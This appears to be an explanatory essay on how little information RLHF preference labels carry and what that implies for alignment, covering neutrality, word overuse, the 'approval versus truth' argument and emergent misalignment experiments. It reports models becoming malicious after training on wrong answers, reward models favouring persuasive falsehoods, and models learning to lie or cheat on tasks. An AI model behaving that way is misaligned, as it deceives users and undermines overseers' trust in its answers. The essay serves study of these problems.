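On controversial subjects, annotators seem to prefer answers that engage with the question without taking sides. In PRISM, answers scored 14 points lower if they declined to give any opinion, 8 points lower if they asserted a definite one, and 9 points higher if their tone was neutral and formal. Training on such labels would tend to make an assistant sound balanced, whatever leanings it had acquired in pre-training.

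A model can also learn an apparent political opinion from labels when the labellers do not hold it. In Community Alignment, answers lost 34 points for emphasising sustainability, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. A reward model trained on these pairs might mark answers down for discussing sustainability even when the question is about the environment.

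### Variety

RLHF can make an assistant's answers less varied even if labellers have no preference about variety. A labeller sees a few answers to one prompt and cannot tell whether the assistant would give nearly the same one every time. Reinforcement learning makes higher-scoring answers more likely. In the earlier example, it turned an even split between two answers into an 88% to 12% split.

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the research, lists low variety as a known characteristic of RLHF-trained models. It adds that they may lose calibration, meaning the probabilities they give to answers no longer match how often those answers are right.

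If variety falls because of the algorithm, changing the algorithm should restore some of it without new labels. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tests a version of RLHF modified to encourage variety while balancing it against quality. Its summaries were 18% more varied than those from standard RLHF for a model with 1 billion weights, and 14% more varied for one with 3 billion. This suggests that labellers' tastes don't explain the whole loss, and that part of it comes from how developers use the labels.

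### Word choice

Readers soon noticed that chatbots overuse words such as "delve" and "intricate". *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compares a base model, Llama 3.2-3B, with the assistant Meta made from it. Each model continued 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. The assistant used "underscore" as a verb 125 times per million words, compared with 4 for the base model. The rates for "nuanced" were 51 and 0.6, but the base model used the word only once or twice, so the size of that increase is unreliable.

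Of 32 words that other researchers had identified as overused by chatbots, 28 were more common in the assistant's text than in the base model's. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback, because Meta's tuning also included demonstrations and safety training. Juzek and Ward argue that those stages are not known to cause word overuse, and they tested directly whether people prefer such words.

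The researchers had the assistant write hundreds of versions of the same abstracts, then selected 30 pairs of similar length, each with one version containing many more of the suspect words. To imitate the people who often compare responses for AI companies, they recruited 400 participants, 90% from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. In the 4,039 judgements that remained after careless responses were removed, participants preferred the version with more of the suspect words 52.4% of the time.

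This result is weaker than it looks. Juzek and Ward's main test treats all the judgements as independent, but each person made up to 20 and each pair received about 135. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs. Its figures imply a margin of error of about 3 points, so the true preference could be from about 49% to 55%. They report the model's result as highly significant, but they appear to have tested whether the share differed from zero instead of from 50%.

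If the preference is real, it could still matter. A 52.4% win rate corresponds to a score gap of about 0.1. If a model produced the two versions equally often, ideal training with β at 0.1 would make it choose the one with the suspect words 72% of the time. Juzek and Ward suggest that people skimming an unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality. Participants seemed to turn against the most conspicuous words, choosing the suspect version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced". The experiment does not explain "delve", because the researchers removed versions containing it and 20 other notorious words.

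Researchers have tested sentence patterns less. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) says RLHF is probably the decisive cause of chatbots' habit of writing "Not X, but Y", but acknowledges that it infers this from research on individual words and does not compare base models with assistants. The pattern is also common in copywriting and motivational posts on the web, so a base model could have learned it before receiving any human feedback.

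### Broad tendencies

The best evidence is for broad tendencies. An assistant can give longer, more agreeable or more confident answers to almost any question, and it can apply a general rule about refusal to requests that no labeller has seen. Research on preference data similarly finds that a few broad features predict much of what people choose. The 32 features in *What's In My Human Feedback?* achieved 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* reports that 5 to 10 concepts account for much of what can be predicted about people's choices in six datasets.

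Tendencies like these would take up little of the information in the labels. Storing an 8-bit weight for each of 32 features would take 256 bits, less than 1% of the 32,000 bits estimated for Anthropic's comparisons.

However, the methods for analysing preference data are much better at finding common preferences than rare ones. A list of 32 features is too short to include a rule as rarely needed as correcting false premises, and the third of the signal that the features don't explain may include many such rules. Even common preferences depend on context. Arena's voters punished refusals that Anthropic's workers rewarded, so a developer who mixes the two datasets is training on contradictory preferences about refusals.

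## What does the small amount of data imply about alignment?

Alignment means getting an AI system to act as its developers and users intend, including in situations they did not foresee. A few tens of thousands of rankings helped to turn GPT-3 into an assistant whose answers people much preferred, even on prompts that no labeller had seen. The small number of rankings does not by itself show that base models already contain human values, that an assistant's behaviour on unfamiliar prompts is unpredictable, or that developers conveyed their intentions mainly in other ways.

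### Were human values already in the base model?

The optimistic argument has three steps:

1. Tens of thousands of human judgements were enough to make a base model behave well on a huge range of prompts.
2. Those judgements carried far too little information to describe human values from scratch.
3. The model must therefore have learned human values in pre-training.

If this is right, alignment is cheap, because developers only have to point a model at values it already has.

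In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) defends part of this view, though he argues from GPT-4's behaviour and not from the number of labels. He was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long argued that alignment is very hard. Yudkowsky had illustrated the difficulty with a genie that is asked to get your mother out of a burning building and throws her out of it, because the wish left out almost everything you cared about.

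Barnett divides the alignment problem in two. Developers need a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would, and then an AI that cares about maximising that function. He thinks MIRI expected both to be hard. He takes GPT-4 as evidence that the function is easier to get than MIRI thought, because anyone can ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good and usually get a sensible answer. He says explicitly that he isn't claiming GPT-4 cares about human values, so even if he is right, alignment could still be hard.

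Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose's 2023 essay "AI is easy to control" puts the risk of human extinction from future AI at about 1%, according to *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, a reply by Byrnes (2023), who is much more pessimistic. One of their arguments is that AIs are "white boxes", since developers can read and change every weight. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* objects that having the weights is very different from understanding them, and that research into what the weights do is slow. This dispute does not depend on how many labels OpenAI collected.

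### Knowing human values and acting on them

In the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Yudkowsky replied that getting something into an AI's preferences is different from getting it into the AI's predictions, and that MIRI had always been talking about preferences. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual-motion machine. The machine might well use them, but the lack of them isn't what stops people from building one.

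Another reply on MIRI's side is that preferences should be harder to get right than beliefs. Reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, because a reasoning flaw that hides the truth about psychology will probably also cause mistakes in economics and biochemistry. But an AI can care less about human welfare without being any worse at astrophysics, so ordinary training doesn't correct that preference.

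The label counts strengthen this argument because nearly every token of pre-training text can correct a model's predictions, but only the demonstrations and rankings corrected InstructGPT's preferences.

Several commenters doubted that the distinction fits language models. One pointed out that GPT-4 is useful because, for a program that writes text, predicting a helpful answer is much the same as giving one. Another accepted that current models care about people's preferences, but said the problem was getting powerful AIs to care robustly. He meant that they should generalise correctly instead of just maximising approval, and that they should still behave well under much stronger optimisation. He would be more optimistic if developers could build models that users couldn't trick into breaking their rules, without relying on separate input or output filters.

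His worry about approval exposes the weak point in the optimistic argument. A small number of labels could be enough to select a rule that the base model found easy to follow, but the labels don't show which rule was selected. Suppose one candidate rule is to prefer the better answer and another is to prefer whichever answer labellers approve of. Suppose also that labellers reliably choose a persuasive but wrong answer on 1% of prompts and the better answer on the rest. About 332 of InstructGPT's 33,207 rankings would then distinguish the two rules, and all of them would favour the approval rule. Collecting ten times as many labels would produce about ten times as much evidence for the approval rule and none against it.

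InstructGPT's success with French stories and computer code can't settle whether it learned to give good answers or answers labellers would approve of, because labellers would have approved of good answers in these cases too. Cases where approval and quality differ are more informative, and the evidence from them is mixed. Anthropic's first reward model favoured the false account of American elections, as we would expect if it had learned to score answers by whether labellers would approve of them. But Claude 2's reward model usually preferred a correction with an explanation to a persuasive falsehood.

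The argument also depends on pre-training text containing the right values. One commenter on MIRI's side thought that a very powerful AI should have unusual values, such as keeping its impact on the world low and remaining open to correction. He didn't expect to find these in the training text because people don't live by them. Someone replied that people write about these ideas, so a language model can learn what they mean. But a model that has learned what accepting correction means won't necessarily accept correction.

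### How much do good answers reveal about other prompts?

The pessimistic argument also starts from the small number of labels:

1. The labelled prompts are a tiny fraction of those an assistant might receive.
2. Many different rules for answering fit the labels equally well.
3. Those rules give different answers on some of the unlabelled prompts.

On this view, good behaviour on labelled prompts is weak evidence of good behaviour on unlabelled ones. The commenter who worried about generalisation comes close to this view, although, like Barnett, he didn't base his on a count of labels.

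A small fraction isn't a problem in itself. Suppose testers draw 1,000 new prompts at random from those customers send, and the assistant handles all of them well. They can then be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 0.3% of such prompts, whether its developers used ten labels or ten million. At a million prompts a day, that could still mean up to 3,000 failures a day. The test also doesn't cover failures that testers wouldn't notice, or kinds of prompt that customers aren't yet sending.

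The claim that many rules fit the same labels is stronger. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, gives the example of a hypothetical base model that can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Both fit the training data perfectly. But a model that plays a liar may lie about other subjects, while one that has switched to Bob may seem ignorant of events in 2022 for the rest of the conversation.

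How much this matters depends on which unlabelled prompts are dangerous. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI can be safe without fully human values, as long as it behaves safely on any input it actually meets that gives it an opportunity to go rogue. This is a lower standard than the one Yudkowsky set with his genie, but RLHF-era labels provide little evidence about whether a model meets it. For example, customers who asked InstructGPT for stories and summaries seldom gave it an opportunity to go rogue.

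However, training favours some of the possible rules over others. If it strongly favours a few broad ones, behaviour on unlabelled prompts could be more predictable than the pessimistic argument suggests, whether that behaviour is good or bad. Experiments with deliberately bad training data provide the clearest evidence that training does strongly favour a few broad rules.

### Training on insecure code

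In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a language model to write insecure code could make it malicious in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and reproduce it at OpenAI. The training data was 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer containing a security flaw. InstructGPT was trained on about twice as many demonstrations.

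The insecure code alone wasn't enough to cause broad misalignment. Giordani (2025) explains in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure answers, but rewrote the requests so that the user had a legitimate reason to ask for flawed code, such as testing a security scanner. These models did not become broadly misaligned. Since the answers were identical, the difference must have come from what it meant to give them in reply to each request.

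Wang and colleagues then tried eight other subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each subject, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They trained copies of GPT-4o on each kind of answer and gave them 44 unrelated prompts. They counted a response as misaligned only if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

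Every set of wrong answers produced misaligned models, and no set of correct answers did. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice. When a user asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice first suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Here a few thousand narrow examples changed behaviour across many subjects, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a small dataset can have only a small influence. The one-bit switch showed that this idea fails in principle. The result doesn't prove that a few bits were enough, because the examples were whole answers. If they averaged 100 tokens, at 2 bits per token, they carried 1.2 million bits, more than InstructGPT's rankings could carry.

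A second experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closer to RLHF. They used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They had another language model score its attempts and reward the inaccurate ones, instead of showing it wrong answers. A score carries far less information than a full answer, but o3-mini still became misaligned on unrelated prompts in many of the tests. The researchers conclude that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it. They don't identify the minimum number of scores needed, and longer training made the models incoherent as well as misaligned.

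Other researchers have reproduced the effect with very small changes to a model. Wang and colleagues cite experiments on models with as few as 0.5 billion weights. Some of these experiments altered only one weight matrix, using a rank-1 adapter. For a matrix of 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, such an adapter has 10,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 25 million in the full matrix.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tests three models trained on medical, financial or sports data. Each model gave eight answers to each of 168 prompts on other subjects. Between 27% and 35% of the answers were misaligned, so even these models usually behaved acceptably.

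The effect has other limits:

- **Dilution.** Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, keeping the total at 6,000. With subtly wrong health advice, misalignment appeared when a quarter of the examples were bad. With insecure code, it took three quarters.
- **Realistic data.** Most of the bad answers came from a language model that the researchers had told to write them. Training on ordinary human-written data caused broad misalignment only if the model became slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned to begin with. Models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks became more deceptive, but not broadly malicious.
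- **Reversal.** After about 120 examples of secure code, the model trained on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers. A similar amount of correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5%.

The model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Its general conduct had recovered more completely than the habit that caused the problem, so a developer who tested only its conversation would have missed the remaining insecure code.

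### Lost training or a different character?

Giordani thinks training on insecure code weakens the model's earlier tuning and makes it behave more like the base model, so he objects to calling the resulting misalignment "emergent". He compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the assistant, and the assistant after training on insecure code. One test measured how likely each was to answer a question about its wishes by saying it wanted to kill humans who were dangerous to it. The probability was low for the assistant, and higher for the base model and the insecure-code model, which had very similar results.

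If Giordani is right, the small number of labels added only superficial good behaviour to a base model that lacked it. But two models can give a sentence similar probabilities for different reasons, and he tested only one family of models.

OpenAI's results also count against erosion as a full explanation. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment with a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. If models became misaligned only because their safety training wore off, this one should have been misaligned from the start. Its initial misalignment score was only 7%, because of bad behaviour in a few narrow areas, but after training on wrong advice it became about as misaligned as the ordinary GPT-4o. However, it had been through other training as an assistant, and that training may have eroded.

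To look for another explanation, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to split GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million features, and found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The most powerful was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters in pre-training text, and several others responded to sarcasm. Strengthening the toxic feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. A "bad boy" persona also appeared in the written reasoning of some of the o3-mini models.

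*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) reports similar results in four open models. Strengthening a single feature in an aligned model made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. The researchers searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Vetter and colleagues found that the harmful training also weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that strengthening some of the weakened features can realign a model. Yet suppressing many of these features in the original model did little to make it misaligned. Losing the assistant's traits therefore seems to contribute to misalignment but doesn't fully explain it.

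### Choosing a character

Marks and colleagues offer a broader theory, the persona selection model, which they credit largely to earlier writers. To predict stories, speeches and forum posts, a base model has to learn the behaviour of many kinds of people and fictional characters. Later training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, and each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. Someone who slips a security flaw into a customer's program without being asked is probably malicious or reckless, so training on such answers makes those traits more likely everywhere. Writing the same code for a security test is evidence only that the Assistant follows instructions.

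This would explain how so few labels could affect so many prompts. The labels would only have to make it clear that the Assistant is a helpful person, not describe what such a person is like. There is some direct evidence that the character exists before tuning. Marks and colleagues cite research identifying a direction in models' internal activity that tracks how much the models behave like an assistant. The same direction exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful human characters.

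The theory only partly supports the optimistic argument, because pre-training text also contains charming liars and people who say whatever pleases their listeners. Suppose developers don't want an assistant to reveal its instructions. They could reward it for saying "I don't know" or for saying "I can't say". Both answers keep the secret, but Marks and colleagues predict that rewarding "I don't know", which is false, will make the Assistant more willing to lie in general. A labeller who checks only whether the secret is kept would not distinguish between the two answers.

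It is also unclear how much of an assistant's behaviour the theory explains. The Assistant could be anything from a person inside a neutral simulation to a mask worn by a system with its own goals. Between these extremes, a model might learn to switch characters whenever a user seems bored, and so pursue engagement even though none of the characters has that aim. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* argues that the effect of three common alignment methods depends partly on which of these possibilities is true.

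One experiment shows that tuning can affect more than the Assistant's lines. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to decide whether the Assistant will solve an easy problem about dice (heads) or write a program for poisoning a city's water (tails). The message stops just before the result, so the model has to continue the user's words. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, its base model typically gave the two results about equal probability. The tuned model's bias toward heads might reflect a preference of the whole system, or the Assistant's traits might have affected how the model writes the user's part.

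Tuning also adds some things that the base model lacks. In one study that Marks and colleagues cite, fewer than 1% of an assistant's internal features were new. New features often concern refusals, questions about the assistant's emotions, and responses to false information. InstructGPT handled false premises badly, so base models may not supply every part of a good assistant.

The RLHF-era counts are weak evidence about models released in 2026, because developers now rely much more on other signals, including AI feedback, written descriptions of the assistant's character, and problems whose answers a program can check. Marks and colleagues note that training after the base-model stage grew substantially in 2025.

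### Did developers convey their intentions in other ways?

The last argument gives comparisons a smaller role:

1. Demonstrations, guidelines and written principles describe the behaviour developers want, whereas a comparison only marks one answer as better than another.
2. InstructGPT's demonstrations probably carried more information than its rankings, and written guidelines influenced both.
3. Anthropic soon replaced its human comparisons about harm with judgements based on written principles.

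One view is that preference comparisons were never the main way of conveying human intent to the assistants. Anthropic's recent work comes closest to this view. Marks and colleagues describe Claude's constitution, a document setting out its intended character, as partly an attempt to create a new model of what an AI assistant can be. Later training elicits that character.

A dataset with more bits doesn't necessarily have more influence on a model's behaviour. Labellers clearly preferred InstructGPT to the model trained on demonstrations alone, so the later training stage, which depended on the rankings, made a large difference.

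Guidelines are hard to count as a rival to comparisons, since removing the rankings would have removed much of the guidelines' effect as well.

Anthropic's first assistant, which had no hired demonstrators and few guidelines, fits the argument even less well. However, the fourteen sample conversations in its starting prompt showed the character Anthropic wanted before workers compared any replies.

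Later experiments show that a written description can change a model's behaviour without any comparisons. In one that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it used German, though they had given it no examples of Pangolin doing so. In a 2026 study, adding more descriptions of well-behaved AIs to the pre-training text made the assistant behave better, and adding descriptions of harmful AIs made it behave worse.

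Developers now use this deliberately. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* compares three ways to change a model's character. Prompting works surprisingly well but isn't stable, altering the model's internal activity has more effect, and training the traits into its weights has the most. None of this shows that written descriptions determined most of the assistants' behaviour in 2022.
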